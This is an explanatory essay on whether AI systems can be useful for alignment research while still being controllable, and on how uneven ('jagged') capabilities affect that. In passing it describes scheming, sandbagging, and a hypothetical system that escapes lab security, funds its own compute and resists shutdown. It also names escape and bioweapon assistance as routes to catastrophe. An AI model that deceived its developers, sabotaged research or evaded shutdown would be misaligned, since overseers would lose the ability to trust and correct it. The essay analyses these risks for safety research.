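# Uneven AI capabilities and the range in which AI is useful for alignment research but still manageable

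## What is the band of useful but manageable AI, and what does "jagged" mean?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Some AI companies hope to have AI systems do much of this research. That hope depends on AI systems becoming good enough at research to speed it up substantially before they become able to cause a catastrophe that existing safeguards would not stop. The band of useful but manageable AI is the set of systems that can speed up the research this much but cannot yet cause such a catastrophe.

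Researchers call AI capabilities "jagged" because systems improve more at some tasks than at others. A model may write software better than most professionals and still judge poorly which experiments are worth running. Writers on the subject usually picture the band of useful but manageable AI as a range on a single scale from weak systems to strong ones, but this unevenness raises doubts about whether such a scale can show where the band begins and ends.

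### Why developers want AI to do alignment research

AI already does some routine tasks in alignment research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists several in *AI for AI safety* (2025): grading the outputs of models in training, labelling the parts of a neural network by what they respond to, and reading a model's written reasoning for signs that it is gaming its tests. A more ambitious goal is a system that handles the whole research process, from proposing and criticising ideas to running experiments and interpreting the results. OpenAI's former "superalignment" team aimed to build such a system, an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, and then use large amounts of computing power to scale up the work.

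The case for using AI in alignment research starts from the fact that human experts are few and, next to a computer program, slow. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues that the sensible target is an AI that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He reasons that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence (a system far beyond human ability that still does what people intend). So if humans could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the research AI, and then finish the job much faster with its help. Critics reply that nobody can safely use such an AI until alignment research has already succeeded. The disagreement is over whether the band exists, meaning whether a system can be that useful while remaining unable to do enormous damage.

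Timing matters because the same AI labour can go into capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more powerful. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops, one in which better AI speeds up the building of still better AI, and another in which it speeds up the work of making AI safe. If only the first loop runs, alignment researchers lose time even though they work as fast as before. For example, if AI doubles the pace of capabilities research, systems that would have arrived in twelve months arrive in six, and alignment researchers without similar help have half as long to prepare for them.

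A doubling is plausible. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, released a study suggesting that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at the developer Anthropic, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). METR redacted the study heavily, so outsiders can do little to check the figure.

If developers can slow down for only a limited period, Carlsmith suggests, they gain the most by doing so while their systems are inside the band. If they pause earlier, they have less AI help during the pause, and if they pause later, they are working alongside systems that could already overpower everyone. He does not treat this argument as decisive. Early pauses might make later ones easier by giving companies and governments practice at coordinating, and a plan to race ahead and slow down at the last moment invites the suspicion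 that nobody will slow down.

### The band on a single scale

Let one number, *c*, stand for how capable a system is. The lower edge, *L*, is the value at which a system becomes useful enough to speed up alignment research substantially. The upper edge, *U*, is the value at which it becomes catastrophically dangerous. The band is then the interval

*L* ≤ *c* < *U*,

and it contains nothing at all unless *L* is smaller than *U*. Carlsmith calls much the same thing a "sweet spot", though his upper edge is narrower: he puts it where AI systems would have a real chance of disempowering humanity despite efforts to stop them. A catastrophe in the broader sense could also come from people misusing a system, for instance to make a biological weapon.

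Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new training method makes models more honest. A system below the band can edit her prose and write short pieces of code, but she does the rest herself. A system inside the band can run the whole experiment over several days and give her results that she can check in an afternoon. If it tried to copy itself to computers outside her laboratory, the laboratory's security would stop it. A system above the band would finish the experiment even sooner, but it could also get past the security, pay for its own computing power and keep running after the staff tried to shut it down.

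All three descriptions concern what a system *can* do. A system above the upper edge might never harm anyone, but people's safety would depend on its choosing not to. This is why researchers worry about scheming, in which an AI deliberately deceives its developers to pursue goals they did not intend. A scheming system inside the band could not cause a catastrophe, as one above the upper edge could, but it could still sabotage the research or deliberately do mediocre work ("sandbagging"). A system inside the band is therefore capable of useful work, but developers still have to get it to do that work well, which Carlsmith makes an explicit condition.

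Both edges depend on how a model is deployed. Better computer security raises *U*, because a system then needs more ability to get past it. Giving thousands of copies free access to the internet lowers *U*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI, notes that many current models do better when they may use more computing power on each answer. The same model might therefore fall short of *L* on a small computing budget and pass it on a large one. Some measures plausibly shift both edges at once. Cutting off a system's internet access, for example, makes it safer but probably also makes it a worse research assistant.

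Comparing two systems therefore requires keeping the same safeguards, tools, permissions, computing budget and number of copies. *L* and *U* then stay constant, and only capability varies.

This still assumes that capability is one number, which Carlsmith openly adopts as a simplification. In the essay before *AI for AI safety*, he places systems along "a single rough dimension", but he concedes in a footnote that capability really has a great many dimensions, so the task is to keep out of unsafe regions. A capability profile describes a system more fully, as a list of numbers giving its levels on several separate capabilities. If all the numbers rose in step, any one of them could serve as the scale and the simplification would be harmless, but they may not rise in step.

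### Where the word "jagged" comes from

The term comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which studied 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4 (the strongest model at the time), and some had GPT-4 plus a short introduction to using it well. In one experiment, 385 of the consultants developed and pitched ideas for new products. In a second, the other 373 worked on a brand strategy case in which they had to reconcile a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes.

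On the product tasks, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked about 25% faster. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that graders also rated their work higher, by more than 40% in the 2023 working paper and about 32% in the version published in *Organization Science* in March 2026. On the strategy case, AI made consultants less accurate. Without it, 84.5% reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the introduction. The model processed the numbers correctly but missed the clue in the interviews, and many consultants accepted its wrong conclusion.

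Dell'Acqua and colleagues used the phrase "jagged technological frontier" for the boundary between the two kinds of task. They called it jagged because tasks on opposite sides can look about equally hard to a person. The experiment shows that such pairs exist but not how common they are, since the researchers deliberately picked a second task that was beyond GPT-4's reach. Measuring how jagged the frontier is would require a broad sample of tasks.

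In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, wrote on social media about "jagged intelligence", his term for how leading models could solve complex mathematical problems yet fail to say whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note for the American Dialect Society, reports that Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultant study, pointed Karpathy to that paper within minutes, and that Karpathy acknowledged he might have come across it before.

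Karpathy's version shifted attention from the tasks to the AI system and added a comparison with people. In remarks quoted by The Indian Express, he wrote that humans' knowledge and problem-solving abilities are "highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood. Melanie Mitchell draws the same contrast in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), writing that one skill often predicts similar skills in humans but not in AI.

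Jaggedness is unevenness in a capability profile relative to the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses. The definition includes this comparison because people are uneven too (a superb surgeon may be hopeless at chess), so unevenness alone would not set AI apart. In practice, jaggedness means that one ability is a less reliable sign of another in AI than in people. An employer who hires an excellent programmer can usually assume that she will notice when a project has gone off course, but cannot assume the same about a model from its programming scores.

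By February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* was using the word "jagged" too. Over 100 experts, some of them nominated by governments, helped prepare the report. In it, Bengio and colleagues contrast gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad with failures at counting the objects in a picture and recovering from basic errors in longer tasks. They write that this variability makes it difficult to assess these systems "with a single metric". It also makes it harder to define the band of useful but manageable AI as a range on a single scale.

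### What is uneven in late 2026

Examples of AI weakness go out of date quickly, so a collection of silly mistakes is poor evidence that systems remain jagged. In April 2026 the Indian Express described chatbots that advised a man to walk to a repair shop 50 metres away, although he had said he needed to take his car there. It also reported that leading systems could not master any of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions that untrained people can solve. By September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% on the test's standard set-up.

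Mollick gives better evidence in a later post, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing, November 2026), written after he tried Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, before its release. He writes that jaggedness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". He asked the model to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. As far as he could tell, there were no public instructions for doing this. Fable read the code of the two programs that controlled the keyboard, worked out how to operate its lights, knob and joystick, and wrote six playable games, all on the first attempt.

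Mollick also asked the model for original academic research. It chose a question about the fees for registering a company, found the data and produced a design that he rated, on a first read, above what he would expect of second-year doctoral students. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. It also didn't preregister the study, though he had asked it to, and it wrote some of its analysis plans after seeing earlier results. This is one user's trial, and Mollick admits that he sometimes could not tell whether the model had shown poor taste or his own requests had been unclear.

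METR's more systematic tests show the same pattern. Its latest results were published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, and models are stronger at coding than at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble alignment research, much of which consists of devising tests and weighing arguments that no program can check.

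The pattern does not seem limited to one company. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. In his newsletter *AI #196*, from the same month, he credits Claude and Levent Alpoge with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, but also says that AI systems are still "remarkably bad" at writing. These are a commentator's impressions, but they match what Mollick and METR found.

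There is less evidence about strategic reasoning, meaning planning over long periods while other agents react. Mollick had Fable plan a business, and the plan would have impressed him if it had come from a team of his MBA students. He stopped before launching the business, so the trial doesn't show how the model would have handled real customers and competitors.

Suppose, though, that a system scores 150 at coding but only 60 at strategic reasoning, on a scale where a skilled human professional scores 100 and the band runs from 90 to 130. Its coding score is above the band and its strategy score is below it, yet the average of the two, 105, is inside. It is therefore unclear where the system belongs on a single scale.

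## When is the band a region rather than an interval?

A system that codes very well but plans badly has an exact place on a chart with coding on one axis and strategic reasoning on the other. The systems that are useful and not yet dangerous might fill a wide strip of that chart, a small corner or none of it, depending mostly on how capabilities combine.

### Usefulness and danger as functions of a profile

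Write a capability profile as

*c* = (*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ),

with one number for each capability. Let *U*(*c*) be the usefulness of a system with that profile for alignment research, and *D*(*c*) its danger. (On the single scale *U* stood for the upper edge; from here on it stands for usefulness.) The band is then every profile for which

*U*(*c*) ≥ *u* and *D*(*c*) < *d*,

where *u* and *d* are two thresholds. The lower edge consists of the profiles whose usefulness just reaches *u*, and the upper edge of those whose danger just reaches *d*. With two capabilities, each edge is a line across the chart. With three, it is a surface.

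The rest of the argument assumes that improving one capability never makes a system less useful or less dangerous. That is roughly right, though there are possible exceptions. For example, a very persuasive system might be less useful if researchers stopped trusting its reports.

The closest earlier statement of this idea is Mateusz's *Bounded AI might be viable*, a post written at the research organisation Convergence Analysis. It describes a "Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities" between two thresholds in a space with one dimension per capability. Mateusz expects systems in this zone to have "spiked" profiles, high on some capabilities and low on others. For example, he would require an AI that searches for new drugs to be good at reading the literature and designing experiments, and forbid it from being good at persuasion or at copying itself to other computers.

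His lower threshold is much higher than the one here, because he wants systems that deliver the main benefits of superintelligence. He also doubts that alignment research as a whole could fit inside his zone. He argues that people need to understand the field a system works in to keep its effects within bounds, and that they understand alignment poorly. He makes an exception only for the parts of the research that people can reliably oversee or verify. He calls the zone's existence a conjecture.

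### When one number is enough

Suppose that all the capabilities depend on a single quantity *g*, such as the amount of computing power used in training, and that none of them falls as *g* rises. Usefulness and danger then never fall either. Usefulness reaches its threshold at some value *g*ᵤ, danger reaches its own at some value *g*_d, and the band is the interval

*g*ᵤ ≤ *g* < *g*_d.

If AI becomes dangerous before it becomes useful for alignment research, or at the same time, the interval is empty. Carlsmith calls the belief that this will happen a "no sweet spot view".

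The band can be an interval even if capabilities are unequal or rise at different speeds. If every system's strategy score were exactly half its coding score, all systems would be uneven, but the coding score would still determine the strategy score. The band becomes a region only if systems with the same coding score can have different strategy scores.

If capabilities vary completely independently, developers could in principle build a system anywhere on the chart. More likely, capabilities tend to rise together, though not perfectly, so systems cluster around a curve. The interval is a good approximation when that cluster is tight but misleading when it is loose.

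Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, considers his one-scale model easy to extend to many dimensions, but his advice on timing relies on an ordering of systems that the extension loses. On a single scale, any two systems can be ranked, so "slow down once you are inside the band" is a clear instruction. On a chart of two capabilities, a system at (9, 2) is neither ahead of nor behind one at (5, 6), and how long a developer has before reaching the upper edge depends on which capability it is improving.

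### Rules for combining capabilities

An AI system might score 9 for coding and 2 for strategic reasoning on an invented scale from 0 to 10. Judging how useful or dangerous it is requires a rule that combines the two scores into one.

An additive combination gives each capability a weight and adds up the results. With weights of 0.7 for coding and 0.3 for strategy (also invented), the system scores

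0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9.

Strength in coding makes up for weakness in strategy at a fixed rate. If strategy falls by one point, a gain of about 0.43 points in coding restores the total.

A weakest-link combination takes the lowest score, which is 2. Raising coding from 9 to 10 changes nothing, and only better strategy would help.

Multiplication lies between these extremes. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named his version after the component whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, a machine with thousands of other parts. He imagines a product that takes *n* tasks to make. A worker's skill at task *i*, written *q*ᵢ, is the share of the product's maximum value that survives on average when that worker does the task. Expected output is

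*E*(*y*) = *k*ᵃ × (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ) × *nB*,

where *k* is the amount of capital, the exponent *a* governs how much capital adds, and *B* is output per worker, with one unit of capital, when nobody makes mistakes. If ten workers each have a skill of 0.95, the product keeps about 60% of its value. If one of them drops to 0.5, it keeps about 32%. The same slip costs more in absolute terms when the other nine are good, because there is more value to lose.

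Kremer also assumes that quantity cannot replace quality within a single production process, so two mediocre chefs cannot do the work of one good chef. This assumption matters a lot for AI because developers can copy AI systems cheaply. If it holds for strategic reasoning, a thousand copies of a poor strategist cannot replace a good one. It fails where a program can check the answers, because a thousand attempts by a weak model may include a correct answer, which the program will find.

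Economists have a formula that covers all these rules, called constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

*M*(*c*) = (*w*₁*c*₁^ρ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where the weights *w* add up to 1 and the number ρ (rho) sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. The table shows what different values of ρ do to three systems, with coding always listed first and weighted 0.7. The bottom row, the maximum, goes beyond the values of ρ that economists normally use, but the same formula produces it.

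| Rule | ρ | (9, 2) | (2, 9) | (6, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (weakest link) | towards −∞ | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 6 |
| Geometric mean (weighted product) | 0, as a limit | 5.7 | 3.1 | 6 |
| Weighted sum (additive) | 1 | 6.9 | 4.1 | 6 |
| Maximum | towards +∞ | 9 | 9 | 6 |

Kremer's product fits the table if we take its *n*th root, where *n* is the number of scores. This gives the geometric mean with equal weights, which ranks systems in the same order as the product, but the product falls more steeply when a score drops.

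The even system scores 6 under every rule, while the coder's score ranges from 2 to 9 depending on the rule. The more uneven a system is, the more the choice of rule affects its score.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, shows how much a real model's overall score can depend on the rule used to combine its scores in different areas. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can do whatever people can.) He took another team's published scores for GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, in ten areas such as mathematics, vision and memory. The ordinary average is 58%, the geometric mean is 16%, and the harmonic mean rounds to zero because the model scored zero for storing long-term memories. Fourati argues that general intelligence needs competence in every area and therefore a strict rule. He may be right, but an AI doesn't necessarily need general intelligence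 to do useful research or cause a catastrophe, so each of these needs its own rule.

### A worked example: how unevenness opens or closes the band

The rules and thresholds here are invented. Suppose a system is useful when the weighted sum of its scores reaches 6. Suppose also that causing a catastrophe takes both coding and strategy, so a system is dangerous when the lower of those two scores reaches 5.

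The coder at (9, 2) is in the band. Its weighted sum of 6.9 makes it useful, and its lower score of 2 is well below the dangerous level. The even system at (6, 6) is also useful, but its lower score of 6 makes it dangerous. No even system is in the band, because even systems become dangerous at (5, 5) and useful only at (6, 6). Anyone who studied only even systems would therefore conclude that the band is empty.

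On the chart, the lower edge of the band is a straight line that slopes down from left to right, and the upper edge is a right-angled corner at (5, 5), with every dangerous system above it and to its right. Unlike an interval, which is always a single piece, this band has two separate pieces. Most of it is a strip along the bottom right, where coding is high and strategy is below 5. The rest is a sliver near the top left, which holds systems such as (4.5, 9.8) that are very strong at strategy but just too weak at coding to do damage. A developer could not move gradually from one piece to the other without building a system that was either useless or dangerous on the way.

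If the two rules switch roles but keep their thresholds, a system is useful when its lower score reaches 5 and dangerous when its weighted sum reaches 6. This would be right if research required both skills, while enough coding ability could cause catastrophic harm however poor the planning. The coder at (9, 2) is now useless because its lower score is 2, and dangerous because its weighted sum is 6.9. The band includes systems with equal scores from (5, 5) up to, but not including, (6, 6). It also includes a few slightly uneven systems, such as (5, 8), but none as uneven as the coder.

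Jaggedness can therefore open or close the band. If each capability has the same weight in usefulness as in danger, the outcome depends on which of the two has the higher ρ, meaning that strong capabilities make up for weak ones more easily. If usefulness has the higher ρ, unevenness reduces danger more than usefulness, which helps, and if danger does, unevenness reduces usefulness more.

It also matters which capabilities are strong. Under the original pair of rules, the reverse profile (2, 9) is safe but has a weighted sum of only 4.1, too low to be useful. Unevenness could still help even if usefulness and danger were both additive, as long as each depended mainly on a different capability. Suppose coding counts for 90% of usefulness and strategy for 90% of danger. The coder then scores 8.3 for usefulness and 2.7 for danger.

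The rules also affect what a developer can safely improve. If danger follows the weakest link, training the coder to write better software makes it more useful but leaves its danger at 2, no matter how much it is trained. Improving its strategy by three points takes it to the upper edge. If danger is additive, every improvement brings the system closer to the edge.

How the band looks also depends on which systems a company builds. With additive usefulness and weakest-link danger, systems whose strategy scores are exactly half their coding scores become useful at a coding score of about 7.1 and dangerous at 10. A company that built only these systems would correctly see an ordinary, fairly wide interval for them, while a competitor that built only even systems would correctly see none for its own.

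### Several routes to catastrophe

There are several routes to catastrophe, not just the one considered so far, and they need different capabilities. A system is dangerous if it can follow any one of them.

If every capability on a route is necessary, the system gets only as far along it as its weakest relevant capability allows. Its overall danger is then how far it gets on its best route:

*D*(*c*) = the maximum, over all routes, of the minimum capability that each route needs.

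Suppose the coder also scores 7 for biology and 8 for explaining things clearly, and that there are two routes to harm. The first is for the system to escape from its developers' computers and act on its own, which takes coding and strategy, and there it scores 2. The second is to help somebody make a biological weapon, which takes biology and clear explanation, and there it scores 7. The system's danger is the higher of these two scores, 7, which puts it outside the band. A weakness protects only if every route needs the missing capability, and the system's poor strategic reasoning provides no protection on the second route because the person making the weapon does the planning.

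AI companies have used the same logic. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an industry policy that sets a model's overall score to its highest score in any risk category the company tracks. It also quotes Anthropic's 2024 threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use such weapons. This threshold already accounts for what the human contributes, because the model only has to supply what someone with an undergraduate science degree lacks.

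Maximums and minimums also occur together in economics. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* offers a theory of why some countries are so much richer than others. In this theory, a problem at any point in a production chain can sharply reduce output, so weak links matter there. Consumers can easily switch between finished goods, so national income depends disproportionately on the most productive parts of the economy. No single value of ρ describes both effects. Danger has the same structure, because an AI needs every capability that a given route to harm requires, but it needs only one such route.

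Adding a route to the list can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a list that leaves out a route can make a system look safer than it is. This makes the upper edge harder to locate, because people may not know every route.

There are also, loosely speaking, several routes to usefulness. A system might be very good at running experiments on neural networks and hopeless at theory, and still speed up the research a good deal. Writing about safety work more broadly, Carlsmith suggests that AI might become able to help with coordination at a lower level of capability than alignment research requires. The more kinds of useful work there are that need only one or two capabilities, the more easily a system with uneven capabilities can be useful.

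### When people or other AIs fill the gaps

A model rarely works alone, so what happens depends on the capability profile of the whole system it works in. Mateusz distinguishes this profile from the model's own. Software that lets a model take actions can raise some of its capabilities, while monitoring its reasoning lowers others.

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, works out what happens when agents with different strengths form a team. It starts with a coder whose skills in coding and writing are (9, 1) and a writer whose skills are (1, 9). Each agent's score is the equally weighted harmonic mean of its two skills, which is 1.8 for both. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages (5, 5) and scores 5, nearly three times as much, although nobody in it has improved. Copies of one AI model gain nothing this way because they all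 have the same gaps, so two copies of the coder still average (9, 1) and score 1.8.

If strategy replaces writing, and usefulness is again additive and danger weakest-link, the coder by itself is in the band, with a weighted sum of 6.6 and a lower score of 1. The strategist by itself is neither useful nor dangerous. Together they average (5, 5), which is dangerous. Averaging may understate the problem. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) describes groups of agents that pass each task to whichever member is best at it. If the pair did this perfectly, its profile would be (9, 9).

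Tomašev and colleagues call a group that reaches general intelligence in this way a "patchwork AGI" and warn that people might not notice when one appears. Testing models separately would not be enough to detect it. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which an operator can push a group of agents over a threshold by improving how they communicate, without changing any single agent.

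Current evidence suggests that such teams are hard to run. In studies that Imas and colleagues cite, teams of language models failed on 41% to 87% of tasks because agents worked at cross purposes, lost information when handing over work or failed to check the work properly. On planning tasks that had to be done in sequence, adding agents cut performance by 39% to 70%. Those studies date from 2025, so newer models may well do better. Imas and colleagues treat the ability to coordinate as a separate capability, and the studies support this, since systems that cannot work together cannot fill each other's gaps.

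People can also fill gaps. Suppose someone with a strategy score of 5 plans for the coder at (9, 2). Together they have a profile of (9, 5), which reaches the upper edge under weakest-link danger. The people who made Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, did all the planning for it.

The same kind of help can also make a system useful. A comment under Carlsmith's essay suggests that people who compensate for an AI's weaknesses might widen the sweet spot, as long as safety work gains more from their help than other work does. Researchers lend their judgement to the research but not to an attack, so usefulness should be worked out from the AI's profile with their help, and danger from its profile without it.

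If usefulness and danger both follow the weakest-link rule with a threshold of 5, no system can be in the band on its own, because any useful system would also be dangerous. But if a researcher with a strategy score of 6 directs the coder, the lower score for research is 6, so the pair is useful. For an attack that the AI would have to plan alone, the lower score is still 2. The coder is then in the band, but only while nobody with good strategic judgement wants to use it to do harm. It would no longer be in the band if such a person stole the model.

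Kremer shows that when production happens in stages, the most skilled workers should take the last ones, because a mistake there destroys the most valuable goods. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands if their work was good enough. A research group short of good judgement might likewise let the AI do the earlier work and save human judgement for the final decisions, though this assumes that people can spot bad work when it reaches them.

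### No common scale, and thresholds that move

Nobody measures coding and strategy in the same units, so the scores 9 and 2 aren't directly comparable. This is a bigger problem for some rules than for others. A weakest-link rule doesn't need shared units if it sets a separate minimum score for each capability, because evaluators only have to find out whether the system meets each minimum.

An additive rule depends on how each capability is scored, because its weights set how much coding a point of strategy is worth. A system that scores 8 on coding and 2 on strategy has a weighted sum of 6.2 and counts as useful. If the strategy test were regraded so that the same performance earned 1, the sum would be 5.9 and the system would fall out of the band without having changed. Scoring both capabilities against human professionals makes the numbers easier to interpret, but it doesn't show how much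 of one skill makes up for a lack of the other.

Strict rules can be too sensitive to very low scores. To avoid multiplying by zero, Fourati replaces every zero with a tiny positive number. If that number were ten thousand times larger, which is still at most 1% of a full score, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 40% instead of 16%. The choice of capabilities also matters. Under a weakest-link rule, each added requirement can lower the score but never raise it, so systems will tend to score lower on a list of twenty necessary capabilities than on a list of five.

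The thresholds also move as safeguards improve. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that companies use capability thresholds because a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk, and that a company may go ahead with a model above the threshold if its safety measures are adequate. A better safeguard usually moves the upper edge for only one route. Stronger computer security makes it harder for a system to escape but doesn't stop it from explaining biology to a user, so each route needs its own threshold.

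Mateusz asks how stable a system's place in his zone would be, and he distinguishes changes inside the system from changes around it. The system might cross the upper edge by learning something new. It might also cross without changing, because a safeguard lapses or another company releases a model that is good at exactly what the system lacks.

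## How uneven are current systems, and do their abilities rise together?

The more tightly real AI systems cluster around one curve on the chart of capabilities, the better an interval describes the band. They cluster tightly if a system that is better than another at coding is usually better at everything else too.

### Measuring how jagged a model is

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose a jaggedness index. It starts by comparing the model with people on each task:

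*z*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ,

where *x*ᵢ is the model's score on task *i*, μᵢ is the average human score, and σᵢ is the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread around that average. A *z*-score of 2 puts the model two standard deviations above the average person, a level that only about 2% of people reach if scores follow a bell curve.

The next step is to clip the *z*-scores at a limit such as 3, so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. Otherwise a single task at which the model is vastly superhuman would swamp all the rest. The index *J* is the standard deviation of the clipped scores *z*′ᵢ around their own mean *m*:

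*J* = √[((*z*′₁ − *m*)² + … + (*z*′ₙ − *m*)²) / *n*].

A model that is equally far above or below people on every task has an index of 0, however good or bad it is overall. But because scores are clipped, progress in coding stops affecting the index once a model's coding score reaches the limit. If its weaker abilities then improve a little, the index falls, even if its coding has improved more.

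Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Gemini models and two tests, AIME 2025 (a mathematics contest marked out of 15) and ARC-AGI-1 (a set of visual puzzles).

| Model | Mathematics (*z*) | Visual reasoning (*z*) | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 0.91 |

The newer model looks smoother because its visual reasoning improved much more than its mathematics. But with only two tasks, the index is half the gap between the two scores, and a different pair of tasks could easily reverse the trend. The mathematics score also had little room to rise, because Gemini 3 Pro already scored 14.25 out of 15 and full marks would have given it a *z*-score of only 2.5. A model with perfect scores on both tests would still have an index of about 0.47, because people's scores are distributed differently on the two tests.

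The two scores also use different comparison groups, expert contestants for mathematics and people in general for the visual score. Compared with ordinary adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, which would raise its index to about 2. Morris and colleagues offer the figures only to illustrate the method and leave measuring real models to later research.

### Six systems with similar profiles

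In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) compared systems across many more abilities. They collected 19,535 test questions and had two language models rate, from 0 to 5, how much each question demands each of 18 abilities. They dropped two abilities on which the raters disagreed and merged the other 16 into eight groups, because questions that demand one ability often demand several others.

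Six models from Google and OpenAI then answered the questions. Prunty and colleagues estimated each model's abilities from which questions it got right, assuming that a model is more likely to succeed when its abilities exceed the question's demands. The table gives averages across the six models. The estimates are on a logarithmic scale, so each extra point means roughly 2.7 times as much ability.

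| Capability | Estimated level | Correct answers where needed |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (knowledge of facts) | 5.59 | 59.0% |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65.2% |
| Language | 4.02 | 58.8% |
| Information integration and control | 3.70 | 58.8% |
| Episodic memory | 3.23 | 56.0% |
| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 | 57.3% |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 | 56.8% |
| Object permanence | 0.29 | 45.8% |

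The systems differed in overall level, but their strengths followed roughly the same order. All were good at recalling facts, using language and understanding people, but poor at planning actions and at instrumental reasoning (roughly, working out what causes what and what a situation allows one to do). The differences between abilities were much larger than the differences between systems.

The strongest system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stood out most in planning, where it scored 4.25 and the next best system scored 2.37. The six systems were much closer together in knowledge and language. So a shared weakness can shrink quickly in one system while the others still have it.

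The order of abilities is less certain than the table suggests. Prunty and colleagues do not assume that level 4 in planning is as hard to reach as level 4 in social cognition, and they have not yet given the questions to people. The percentages of correct answers are also much closer together than the estimated levels, because most questions need several abilities at once and the statistical model has to infer which one caused a failure. The three weakest abilities were the hardest to distinguish from others in the model.

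The results also depend on the choice of systems and questions. None of the six systems is among today's strongest models, and one, GPT-4o mini, dates from 2024. They had no tools and worked mostly on text, and few questions tested long-term planning. Low scores for action planning are therefore only indirect evidence about strategic reasoning, which also involves how other agents react.

### The case for a general factor

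Psychologists noticed more than a century ago that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A general factor is a single underlying quantity that statistically explains much of the variation in test scores. In people, it typically accounts for 40–60% of that variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Among AI models, it often accounts for more.

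In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan and colleagues used this regularity to predict how models perform on new tasks. They summarised existing models' benchmark scores with a few components, then used those components to predict performance on other tasks, including ones in which a model acts as an agent. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks also rise with general capability, so a better safety score may just mean that the model is more capable.

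The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which treats capability as one quantity and combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale. Few models have been tested on all 41, so the method works out how hard each benchmark is by comparing the scores of models tested on several. If models that score 80% on one benchmark score only 30% on another, the second must be harder, and a good result on it counts for more.

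A single scale of ability fits the data fairly well, because models that rank high in one field tend to rank high in others. Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.79 within a category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 between categories. (A correlation of 1 means two benchmarks rank models identically, and 0 means their rankings are unrelated.)

Factor analyses from 2026 support the same conclusion. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed the scores of 89 models on twelve benchmarks from a public leaderboard, counting a model separately at each level of effort, for 96 configurations in all. One component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. The second accounted for less than a single benchmark's share, and less than the second-largest component can reach in random data, so Zhu kept only the first. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of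 LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks.

Other researchers have counted more factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 analysis by Burnell and colleagues that found three: language modelling, comprehension and reasoning. Zhu mentions another analysis that found eight, and points out that the number depends on the rule for deciding which factors to keep. The number also depends on the tests. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that factor analysis can reveal the structure of a mind only if the tests cover most of its relevant abilities, and that studies of language models have not met this condition.

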